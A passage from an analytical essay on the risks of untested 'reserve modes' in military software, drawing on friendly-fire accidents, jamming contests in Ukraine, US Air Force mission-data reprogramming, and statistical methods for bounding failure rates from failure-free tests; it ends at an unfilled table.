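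TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* (2024) quotes US auditors, who reported that the cruiser had recently passed a test, intercepting a target with its updated combat software in June 2024. That test showed that the ship could intercept a target. A test for this accident would have sent friendly aircraft back towards the ship while Link 16 and IFF failed intermittently, and checked whether the crew noticed and held fire.

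*Aegis Modernization Program*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes later tests on a similar ship, the cruiser *Chosin*, in March 2025. The *Chosin* may not have run the same version of Aegis as the *Gettysburg*. The tests found performance problems both in Aegis and in the network that combines radar data. Mechanical trouble on the ship cut the tests short, and DOT&E still has too little data to judge how effective that series of Aegis versions is. Navies evidently take complicated software to war before testing is complete, even when the software is not secret.

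### Whether crews and procurement explain these cases better

In most of these cases, somebody had seen a warning before the accident. Israeli users had measured the drift in the Patriot's gate, testers had seen the system misclassify tracks, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew had experienced IFF faults for weeks. Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error involving Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. A sceptic could therefore argue that novelty had little to do with these accidents, because the organisations had the information and failed to use it, and that better training or procurement would have helped more than further tests.

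Hawley traces the Patriot shootdowns to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He describes an organisation that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. *Machine Failing* makes a related argument about Dhahran, blaming a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractor. It puts more weight on the low priority that specialists gave the fix, whereas GAO recorded a delay in transport. Both could be true, since low-priority cargo usually waits longer for a flight.

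Crew error explains much of what happened on the *Gettysburg*, where the captain could have questioned the identification. It explains almost nothing about Ariane 5, which had no crew, or about Dhahran, where the operators could not see the clock error. The Tornado case is in between. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. If a crew follows its instructions and still shoots down a friendly aircraft, the fault lies with whoever wrote the instructions or chose the values in the computer.

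Procurement is a stronger rival explanation, but it adds to the explanation from new conditions more than it replaces it. A weakness remained in the software because of poor feedback from users, and it did harm once conditions changed. The Patriot had the same rounding error in every short peacetime exercise, and the error might have stayed harmless for many more years if the system had not run for such long periods in 1991. With better feedback from users, someone might have removed it before then.

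The objection also strengthens the case against reserve modes. Several of these warnings came from use. Israeli crews ran their Patriots for eight hours, air forces flew exercises with IFF, and the *Gettysburg* spent months at sea. A mode that a force never uses outside a few secret tests would produce far fewer warnings, and fewer people would be allowed to read them. If organisations often ignore evidence they already have, a policy that also limits new evidence needs strong safeguards to compensate.

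Remedies that rely on operators are hard to apply to autonomous weapons. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to have more control over major actions, and Hawley wanted operators with much more expertise. Neither is possible for a munition that selects its own targets after losing contact. Its designers would have to build a well-trained operator's caution into the software, for example by making it hold fire when identification data is old or missing.

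### What accident reports leave out

Inquiries usually follow failures. If a force turned on a secret jamming technique and it worked, few people would ask for an investigation, and the force would have good reason to keep quiet so it could use the technique again. Because successes mostly go unreported, readers can't calculate a failure rate from published reports. Four reported failures of newly activated settings would mean a failure rate of 10% if armed forces had activated 40 such settings, but 1% if they had activated 400.

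Even when someone has counted the successes, the failure rate depends on the denominator. US Patriots made 11 engagements in 2003, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so Hawley puts the rate of friendly fire at 18%. Dividing the same two losses by the 41,000 sorties coalition aircraft flew gives a rate of about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board thought Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate even lower. All three calculations are correct, but none measures how often an untried setting fails.

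The nine missile engagements are also a reminder that new equipment often works, which a study of the shootdowns alone would miss. The board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Some used the PAC-3, a new interceptor designed to hit its target directly. The board described the incoming missiles as relatively slow, and they did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, so this was not the hardest possible test.

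Investigators can find something new in almost any military operation. Suppose untested conditions were present in every one of a group of accidents, but also in nine out of ten successful operations. They would be only 1.1 times as common in accidents, which is weak evidence that they cause accidents. If they were present in only one in ten successful operations, they would be ten times as common in accidents, and the evidence would be much stronger. Accident reports show how often untested conditions were present in accidents, but almost never how often they were present in successful operations.

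The tests that would have caught these faults also look more obvious now than they did beforehand. It was reasonable to expect Ariane 5's engineers to simulate the planned flight, but it is less clear that anyone should have thought to test a returning tanker aircraft, a landing helicopter, a faulty IFF display and an intermittent data link together. Engineers preparing a reserve mode would have thousands of such combinations to choose from and limited time on secure equipment to test them.

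Some of the missing reports cover failures. The Defense Science Board's full findings, the Danish procurement agency's technical account and DOT&E's assessments of recent Aegis versions are all secret. A December 2004 newspaper article in the AI Incident Database says that the US military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18. In the *Gettysburg* case, accounts by the aircrew reached social media before the Navy published anything. Investigators found that this happened because the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be held accountable. A reserve mode that failed without obvious signs might leave no such witnesses. If a secret jamming technique had no effect and the enemy shot down the aircraft using it, its operators might conclude that the enemy's radar was better than expected.

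## What recent wars show about hidden modes and rapid updates

Accident reports leave out most of the occasions when new settings worked. During a war, outsiders can see some of these successes too, as a weapon works, becomes less effective and sometimes recovers. Nearly all of this evidence is about ordinary equipment, so it applies to reserve modes by analogy. One account from 2022 may be about an actual reserve mode.

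### A suspected reserve mode on NATO's border

Twelve American F-35 fighters landed in Germany eight days before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They spent the next months mapping air defences from outside Ukraine's borders. Their wing commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, told Defense News (2023) that the aircraft did not identify a Russian SA-20 surface-to-air missile system, although he and the intelligence staff knew what it was. He explained that it was "operating, potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before". The F-35 flagged the object, specialists updated the data and reloaded it, and NATO aircraft could then identify and locate the system.

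Andrle said only that the radar was "potentially" in a reserve mode. A gap in the F-35's threat library or a recent modification to that one radar would have looked the same from the cockpit. He did not say how long the update took. The case went smoothly partly because other intelligence had already identified the object.

If Russia did turn on a reserve mode for its war with Ukraine, it also exposed the mode to NATO, which was not fighting. Axelrod's model has one owner and one target, so it leaves out the possibility that using a mode in one war destroys its value against a more important enemy.

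The US campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, would have been an obvious occasion to use reserve modes. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2026) reports that it began on 28 February with nearly 300 fighters, 20 bombers, and electronic warfare and other aircraft. Aviation Week's *Space Force EW Mission Highlighted In Iran War* covers a public update that the US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, gave on 11 March. The size of the force and official praise for electronic warfare don't show that anyone used a reserve mode, so any claim that they did is speculation.

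The evidence is firmer for another part of the crisis configuration, the connections between systems. Air University's *Epic Fury*, a US Air Force page on lessons from the campaign, proposes making the "ad-hoc" integration of air and missile defence permanent. Some of the wartime links were apparently improvised, so they would have had little record of peacetime use.

### How long an advantage lasted in Ukraine

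The best dated figures on lost accuracy come from confidential Ukrainian assessments written between autumn 2023 and April 2024 and obtained by The Washington Post. In early 2023, more than half of Ukraine's GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets. Within months the rate fell below 10%, and Ukraine stopped using them. According to the assessments, Russian jamming caused the drop, but the final rate is uncertain because crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and observers missed many of the impacts.

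JDAMs, kits that turn ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones, had a less steady decline. They surprised Russia in February 2023, but within weeks jamming was making some of them miss by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. In May, the United States and the manufacturers delivered guidance systems that resisted jamming better. Russia added countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July. The original surprise lasted weeks and the fix about two months, but the weapon never became useless, and more than 60% of the bombs hit for much of the year.

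These are about the closest public figures to "stealth" in Axelrod and Iliev's model, the chance that a weapon stays usable after its owner has used it. They may be a poor guide to reserve modes. A reserve mode might last longer, because Russia had prepared for years to jam GPS and nobody can prepare as thoroughly for a signal they have never received. But it might also stop working sooner, because Russia had to place jammers along a very long front, while an enemy that records a new radar waveform may only need to change a file.

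Reported cases probably also make advantages look shorter-lived than they are. Ukraine prepared the assessments to get help from its suppliers, so it had reason to dwell on failures, and both sides conceal what is working best. The GBU-39, a small American bomb that hit its target nearly 90% of the time, appears to be an exception, but Ukraine had first received it in November 2023, so its record covered only about five months. Ukrainian officials expected even the weapons that were still effective to decline within a year.

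Russia's glide bombs went through a similar cycle. Their Kometa antennas combine signals from several elements to cancel whatever arrives from a jammer's direction. In principle, eight elements can cancel seven jammers in different directions. Russia moved to eight channels in early 2024, and the leader of the Ukrainian team Night Watch says in Trench Art's *To Deflect Russia's 'Miracle' Glide-Bombs, a Ukrainian Team Invented a New Jammer* that the team responded with "eight-fold jamming coverage". In early 2025, upgraded antennas defeated the team's Lima jammer. The team's engineers recall in League of Ukrainian Canadians' *Ukraine's latest defense against Russian missiles* that they needed three months to develop a version that worked. Russia then introduced an antenna with 12 channels, the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported.

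The two sides' accounts of early 2025 are hard to reconcile. The Ukrainian engineers say their jammers had stopped working, but EurAsian Times' *Russia Losing Battlefield Advantage! Ukraine Cripples Moscow's "Hardest Hitting" Weapon* quotes a Russian military blogger known as Fighterbomber, who wrote on 25 February that the bombs "do not hit". Both were admitting trouble on their own side, which is usually more believable than boasting, but the engineers had a new product to promote and the blogger may have wanted better antennas. Perhaps old and new antennas were in use at the same time. Euromaidan Press' *Constant contest* reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, officially confirmed in 2025 that jamming could divert the bombs, though he was also a partisan source.

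Drones can change faster. On 13 September 2025, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov observed that Russia was finishing tests of Molniya attack drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. By late September, Russian forces were using them near Lyman, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank. The cable reduces the drone's range and the weight of the warhead it can carry, but jamming cannot affect the cable. A force could spend months perfecting a secret jamming technique and then find that it does not work on the enemy's new drones because they do not use radio.

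An outside company can also end an advantage. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite service. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range, and that Russian forces were looking for substitutes. Every drone that relied on Starlink was vulnerable to such a block, however well its own software worked.

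Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, said Russia had fitted some of its Shahed attack drones with jammers to disrupt the drones sent to intercept them. He declined to call this a "super innovation", according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*.

### Why outsiders struggle to identify a new mode

Russia's Iskander ballistic missile is the most interesting recent candidate for a changed mode. Reports in 2025 claimed that new software was helping it to evade Ukraine's Patriot interceptors. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis published by a British defence think tank, tested that claim against records of Russian strikes:

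| Period in 2025 | Missiles launched | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

The October fall in Ukraine's interception rate could reflect a new mode, but two attacks had made the summer rate unusually high. Ukraine intercepted 25 of 35 missiles in those attacks, and without them the summer rate would have been 29%. Ukraine also has only about six Patriot batteries, so a missile may get through because Russia aimed it at an undefended place.

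RUSI considers two explanations plausible. Russia may be firing the missile on a steeper path, which makes it faster and more manoeuvrable as it descends, or it may have improved the missile's decoys. Better decoys would fit the reports of new software, but there is no concrete evidence for them. A steeper path would need little or no new code. Russia's state news agency reported that an Iskander flew unusually high in a 2017 exercise, so Russia may have had that option for years. If so, the surprise came from a procedure that Russia had already shown in public and then seldom used.

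Ukraine's air defenders have better data than RUSI, including radar recordings and wreckage. But they too have to work out whether the enemy has a new mode, has changed its targets or has just been lucky. A force that mistakes bad luck for a new mode could load an unnecessary update and introduce a fault.

### The US Air Force's three-hour goal

The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which the US Air Force created in 2021, writes mission data for more than 70 systems. Its commanders' statements show how the Air Force's ambitions have changed, although they were also seeking money, staff and better tools.

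In September 2023 Colonel Joshua Koslov, then commander of the Spectrum Warfare Wing, set a "moonshot" goal of delivering updated data within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat. The Air Force had been updating F-15s and B-52s every quarter. The goal covered only the most dangerous threats, according to Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023), and Koslov admitted that there was not yet a way to move terabytes of data from the front that fast. He said in *Spectrum Warfare Wing's Koslov eyes fast retooling for 'wicked threats'* (Demarest, 2023) that the quarterly cycle had lasted through the Cold War because the equipment saw little fighting.

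By June 2024, after an exercise called Rapid Raven, Koslov was reporting success with more than half of the systems, but what he meant by success is less clear. Breaking Defense calculated that at least 35 systems could meet the deadline. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours* quotes him as saying "near or underneath" it, which would include some that missed. The starting point may also have changed. Breaking Defense's 2024 article counts three hours from when the wing receives intelligence on a threat, not from when a pilot detects it, which would leave out the slow transfer of data from the front.

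Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, wanted to go faster still but refused to name a target. He argued in DefenseScoop's *'We can go faster' on EW reprogramming* (2024) that people who meet a number think they are good enough. In December 2024 he also declined to describe the current cycle to Air & Space Forces Magazine, whose article *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* cites a US Navy press release. According to the release, one of the wing's squadrons had halved the production time for Marine Corps F-35 data and "cut days off our timeline". If halving the time saved days, production still took days. The wing might work much faster in an emergency, but its ordinary production for the newest fighter was still far from three hours.

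In September 2025 Fenner said the wing had in some cases halved the time needed to reprogram waveforms, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force's EMSO wing* (Weichel, 2026), an official account of a general's visit, describes staff validating and verifying mission data but gives no times. The wing has good reason to keep such figures from an enemy, so their absence is not evidence that progress has stopped.

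A fast update helps only if the unit loads it. At an Air Force Red Flag exercise, a fighter unit "lost" several aircraft to a simulated threat that was missing from its mission data. The wing sent a new file in time for the next mission, but the unit did not know it had the file and lost aircraft again. It loaded the file before the third mission and had no such losses. Koslov told C4ISRNet that in a war the Air Force would have to "track who has data and who doesn't".

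### Testing in a hurry

A few hours leaves little time for testing. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a faster wartime process that the wing has tried out, built around a "Mission Data Risk Matrix" that balances speed against a full technical review. Engineers use the matrix to tell commanders how much risk a new file carries, which is better than presenting every file as equally sound. But the rating is only useful if files rated low-risk fail less often, and it takes many releases to establish that.

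Ukraine's F-16s are a documented case of jamming data prepared during a war. The jets came from European air forces and carried an electronic warfare system that the United States does not own. In 2024 the U.S. Air Force's 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron used Danish and Norwegian data to work out how the system operated in two weeks, then sent staff to a partner country's laboratory to write and test the new jamming data, according to Aronson's *Dominate the spectrum*. The Air Force did not name the system. The War Zone's *Electronic Warfare Systems On Ukraine's F-16s Getting Specially Tuned To Russian Threats* notes that some of the aircraft carry Danish pylons with missile-warning sensors and room for jammers.

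The squadron's director called the result a "best-ever mission data file". Aronson describes laboratory tests but no flight tests or combat results. Later versions were to draw on Ukrainian combat reports, whereas foreign customers usually send feedback from training. Combat reports are much better evidence of how Russian radars react, but Ukrainian pilots risk their lives to collect them.

Even a few weeks' warning can make a large difference. Lieutenant General Bruce Wright, a retired US Air Force officer, recalled that a team from Eglin checked his unit's jamming pods in Qatar in December 1990, shortly before the Gulf War. The pods "weren't going to work in combat", and the team fixed them. Wright gave this account in AFA's *A Fireside Chat with Col. Joshua Koslov, 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing Commander* (2023), more than 30 years after the event. If it is accurate, pods that had been in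 service in peacetime would have failed on the first night of the war.

At the same event, Koslov said that the Air Force's older tests and assessments usually pitted one system against one threat. War would involve many systems on each side, which is much harder to model because engineers must predict how enemy radars will react to jamming and decoys. Later that year he complained that the Air Force had no way to assess whether an F-35 was ready for electronic warfare. The wing is forming a group to make such assessments, but C4ISRNet reported in 2024 that the group would not be fully active until 2027. In the meantime, the wing has used large exercises. *350th SWW assesses EW integration, data at Bamboo Eagle 25-1* (Smith, 2025) describes one held in February 2025 as a chance to test and improve mission data.

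A proven weapon can also fail in a new configuration. Ukraine tested a ground-launched version of the accurate GBU-39 bomb in the war, and Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that it was ineffective compared with the air-dropped version. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, described an adapted weapon, which experts took to be this one, that had failed because of jamming and other problems. He said that soldiers fighting for their lives will try something three times and then throw it aside. They might abandon a reserve mode just as quickly, even if it needed only a small correction.

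### Practice in change, or an untried configuration every week

An optimist could conclude that constant updating makes peacetime reserves less valuable. If an enemy can answer a new signal within a day, a force that hides the signal for 20 years gains an advantage for only one night. Koslov plans on roughly that basis. He expects an enemy to begin a war with unseen modes, and he wants rapid answers because otherwise "night two doesn't go well for us". Weekly data updates also leave a force with less to change all at once when a war begins, and they give crews practice, which makes them more likely to notice a missing file.

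This argument is strongest where the enemy can defeat the mode just by adding a library entry. Ukraine took three months to answer the upgraded Kometa antennas because it had to develop a new jammer, not just identify a signal. A mode that forces the enemy to build new equipment may still be worth hiding for years. A mode that works for only one night can also be decisive if it allows bombers to destroy the radars and airfields the enemy needs for the next night.

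A pessimist could reply that combat has replaced testing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each update has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. A force that updates quarterly then has about an 8% chance of at least one such fault in a year, while a force that updates weekly has a 65% chance. But if each fault lasts until the next update, both forces spend about 2% of their time with a faulty file, because the weekly force has more faults but removes them sooner.

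The two schedules may be about equally harmful for a jammer that merely works badly. But the weekly schedule is worse for a weapon that attacks whatever its library identifies as hostile, because much of the harm could come in the first hours after an update. Weapons already receive data updates directly. According to DefenseScoop (2025), a squadron that the wing reactivated in 2025 reprograms the HARM radar-homing missile, among other systems.

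Rapid updates also strain legal safeguards. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army lawyers, discusses an enemy who puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons fail to recognise them. The weapons might need new software within hours. But under US Army policy, a central office reviews each weapon before use, and must review it again if soldiers substantially change its intended use or effects. The lawyers think this office could not keep up, and suggest that lawyers in the field do the first review. They also ask when retraining an autonomous weapon on new enemy tactics should require another review. Local review would be faster, but the reviewers could face pressure to approve a weapon because they would work beside commanders who need it that night.

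Ukraine's experience with frequent updates should reassure us less about networked autonomous weapons than about manually controlled drones. Narang (2026), a study for the Indian military, describes drone autonomy in Ukraine and the Middle East as rising gradually from fully manual control. If a bad setting makes a manually controlled drone lose its link, the pilot loses one drone and can warn other crews before they fly. In networked weapons that fire on their own, a common-mode failure, in which the same fault affects many weapons at once, might leave no time for a warning.

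## How much failure-free testing can prove

Suppose a force secretly tests a reserve mode 300 times and it never fails. Statisticians have a standard method for working out how much such a record proves. The method works for any equipment, but the studies that use it concern nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, so their findings apply to reserve modes only by analogy.

### From clean trials to a failure rate

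A clean record cannot show that a mode never fails. It can only rule out failure rates so high that the record would have been a remarkable piece of luck. Let p be the probability that the mode fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it works in all n of them is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is the solution of

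(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. If the true rate were 1%, a force that used the mode in 500 engagements should expect about five failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. The bound means that if the rate were above 1%, a clean run of 300 would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. For 99% confidence, testers use 4.6/n instead.

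If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials instead of about 300 to support the same 1% bound, and that total is enough only if engineers leave the software unchanged. Repairing it produces a new program, and *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the nuclear industry then restarts the count of trials.

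The two statisticians list the conditions that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, sets for this method. The test inputs must occur in the same proportions as in real use, the trials must be independent, and testers must be able to recognise a failure. Failures are easy to recognise in a reactor's protection system, which should shut the reactor down in every simulated emergency. They are harder to recognise in a secret jamming technique, because if the simulated radar is easier to fool than the enemy's real one, testers will record successes in trials where the technique would have failed against the real radar.

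### Why peacetime hours do not carry over

Equipment rarely fails equally often on every kind of input. Its overall failure rate is a sum over input types, each weighted by how often it occurs:

failure rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here f is the share of all inputs that belong to a given type, and p is the probability of failure on an input of that type. The shares make up the operational profile. Moving from peace to war can change every f without changing any p.

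A hypothetical receiver never fails on familiar signals but fails on 20% of signals with an unusual pulse pattern. Signals with that pattern make up 0.1% of what it receives in peacetime and 50% of what it receives in war.

Peacetime: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

Wartime: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%

The failure rate rises by a factor of 500 even though the receiver is unchanged. Peacetime use would probably not reveal this, because the receiver has an 82% chance of completing 1,000 peacetime uses without failing. Its owners would then calculate an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for peacetime, but the wartime failure rate is more than 30 times higher.

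Bishop and Povyakalo calculated how much the bound can change when the mix of inputs changes. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of input, which gives a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. Only six of the tests belong to the rarest class, so the failure rate on that class could be as high as 39%. This hardly matters while the class makes up 0.2% of use. If its share rises to 10.2%, the bound for the whole system rises to 4%, 40 times the original.

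They also found that fairly few extra tests can remedy this. Adding 300 tests of the rare class keeps the bound at about 0.2% after the same shift. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes keeps it at 0.1%, whichever class becomes more common, as long as no share grows by more than ten percentage points. So a force does not have to predict the wartime profile exactly if it tests every kind of input often enough.

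But someone has to list the kinds of input, and an enemy's own reserve mode will be missing from the list or present only as a guess. If half of the wartime inputs belong to a kind that nobody has tested, no number of other tests can bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 50%.

The same reasoning applies to the separate parts of a program. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each segment of code runs. Code that runs ten times as often in war as in testing counts for ten times as much in the bound. This adjustment can't be made for dormant code that has never run, because there is no test data to adjust.

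Engineers often choose difficult cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. This is a good way to find faults, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) explains that it does not show how much risk remains. For that, testers also need to know how often each kind of case occurs in use. Three hundred failure-free runs against the most difficult signals engineers can invent are encouraging, but the 3/n formula does not apply to them.

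### Five hundred copies of one program

Reserve modes also make it harder to assume that failures are independent. Suppose a force launches 500 munitions, each with a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the force should expect about five failures, and the chance of more than 15 is below one in 10,000. But identical munitions share code and data, so a single fault can make many of them fail together, which is called common-mode failure. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 500 do, which still averages five failures. A commander can plan for five duds scattered across a campaign, but probably not for losing the whole stock at once.

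Tests also provide less evidence about software when all the munitions run the same code. Playing one recorded signal to 300 munitions tests their antennas and wiring 300 times but their software only once. If testers play ten different signals to 30 munitions each, the software has had ten trials, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 trials would give.

Having separate teams write different programs for the same job helps, as diversity did on the *Iver Huitfeldt*, but multiplying the programs' small failure probabilities doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often they will fail together. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) describes the best-known test of this idea, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs.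 Each version failed on average on 0.07% of inputs, but different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Part of the reason is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

A long test also doesn't settle whether two programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that vote, each failing once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, any two would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. If two instead failed together once in 100,000 hours, over 300 times as often, a year of testing would still most likely show no joint failure.

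Even mild dependence between trials can distort the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if assessors begin with too little confidence in a system, a growing record of failure-free tests will eventually lower it further. A plausible reason is that a very long run of successes starts to look like the same easy test repeated.

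### Why tests alone cannot show very high reliability

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, asked what it would take to test software to the standard expected of flight controls, which is at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to an average of 10 billion hours between failures. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies side by side.

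Finding and repairing faults does not solve this problem, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and found that the last necessary repair alone would take at least 45,000 years of testing. They concluded that engineers must either accept lower reliability requirements or give up measuring reliability, and they considered both options unsatisfactory.

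Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They considered an observer who starts with no particular belief about a program's failure rate and watches it run without failure for t₀ hours. The probability that it then survives a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 100 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 100 without one, and a 9% chance of running another 1,000. A reserve mode that has run for 100 hours in secret tests and must then run for weeks across a whole front faces roughly these odds.

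They also considered whether a good development record could fill the gap. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A laboratory whose last eight reserve modes all worked would therefore have a 90% chance of success with the ninth, assuming the ninth is as similar to the others as they were to one another. That is useful, but far from enough to support a claim of one failure in a million.

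Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers stood by their message but rejected the common reading that it set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and faster computers have moved it by making enormous numbers of simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then shifts from the number of tests to whether the simulator and the program that marks the results are correct.

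### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Before these tests, engineers have usually inspected the design, tested its parts and built similar equipment. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. An assessor states a prior, meaning how probable each possible failure rate seemed before the tests, and then updates it with the results. But when no failures occur, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate.

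Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. It grew partly out of Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. The assessor might say only, "I am 90% sure that this mode fails no more than once in 1,000 uses." Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the least favourable answer that any of them gives.

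Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a formula for the case of self-driving cars. Let g be the failure rate that the designers aimed for, θ the assessor's initial confidence that they achieved it, and b the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n clean trials, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than b is at least

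θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

The formula assumes a very pessimistic prior. The true failure rate is exactly g if the designers succeeded and just above b if they failed, where tests are least likely to reveal the shortfall. With θ at 90%, g at 0.1% and b at 1%, 83 clean trials raise the confidence to 95%, compared with about 300 under the 3/n method. If θ is only 10%, the assessor needs 569.

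The same pattern holds for much stricter safety requirements. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief, so it is only as reliable as the evidence for that belief. For cars, the evidence might be a simple, separately verified safety system, but for a reserve mode it would have to come from the few engineers cleared to see the design.

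The method also keeps most of the old assumptions. The software must stay the same during the trials, the failure probability must be constant, and the trials must be independent and representative. When the environment changes, the earlier trials are no longer representative, so Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a car that has driven 69 million miles without a failure in one city and moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. With 1% doubt, it needs about 19 million more miles. With 20% doubt, it needs about 170 million, far more than the first city required, because the assessor has replaced a strong belief about the car with a weaker one about how the two cities compare.

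Evidence gathered before conditions change may be worth little afterwards. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car tested in winter and then used in summer. Even assuming 90% confidence that summer driving was no worse, they found that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones.

This argument depends on confidence that the new environment is no harder on the weapon than the old one, and few assessors would be confident of that when the weapon moves from peace to war. In Zhao and colleagues' model, if the confidence that the new environment is no worse does not exceed the initial doubt about the old one, the method guarantees no confidence, however many failure-free trials follow. This would be the result for an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in a weapon's peacetime performance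 but sees only a 10% chance that war is no harder. It would be better to set the peacetime record aside and ask what evidence there is about the weapon in war.

How much a clean test record proves depends on the claim it is used to support. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated the worst-case chance that software will handle a given number of future tasks without failing. An assessor who is 90% sure that a mode fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and who then sees 300 clean trials, can be more than 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But by Salako and Muhammad's method, the worst-case chance of getting through the next 500 engagements without a failure is only about 58%. A briefing that gave only the 99% figure could mislead a commander, even though the figure is accurate.

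How testers record failures also affects what testing can prove. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can brake when it should not or fail to brake when it should. The equivalent errors for a weapon are attacking a friend and failing to attack an enemy. Suppose the weapon makes one error in testing, an attack on a friend. A sceptical assessor may suspect that a good weapon would make errors only of the other kind. If so, the error proves that the weapon is not good, and no amount of further testing can restore confidence. But if the log records only that one failure occurred, the same assessor can regain confidence after enough failure-free trials, so the vaguer log supports the more optimistic claim. Assessors can avoid this permanent loss of confidence if they have evidence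 that even a good weapon makes some errors of each kind.

### A more modest target

A commander could fairly reply that weapons need not be held to an airliner's safety standard. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because advanced technology protects people from the enemy, even though simpler designs would be less prone to dangerous faults. It makes sense to compare the weapon with whatever the force would use instead.

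Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of aircraft get through enemy defences using familiar jamming. With a reserve technique, 95% get through if it works and 50% if it fails. The reserve technique is the better choice unless it fails more than about 55% of the time. Four trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, provided the trials represent the conditions of the future war.

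Stricter targets are also achievable. The table gives the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence, first by the classical method and then by Zhao and colleagues' formula, assuming that the designers aimed for a failure rate ten times lower than the one claimed.

| Highest failure rate claimed | Classical method | 90% sure beforehand | 50% sure beforehand | 10% sure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
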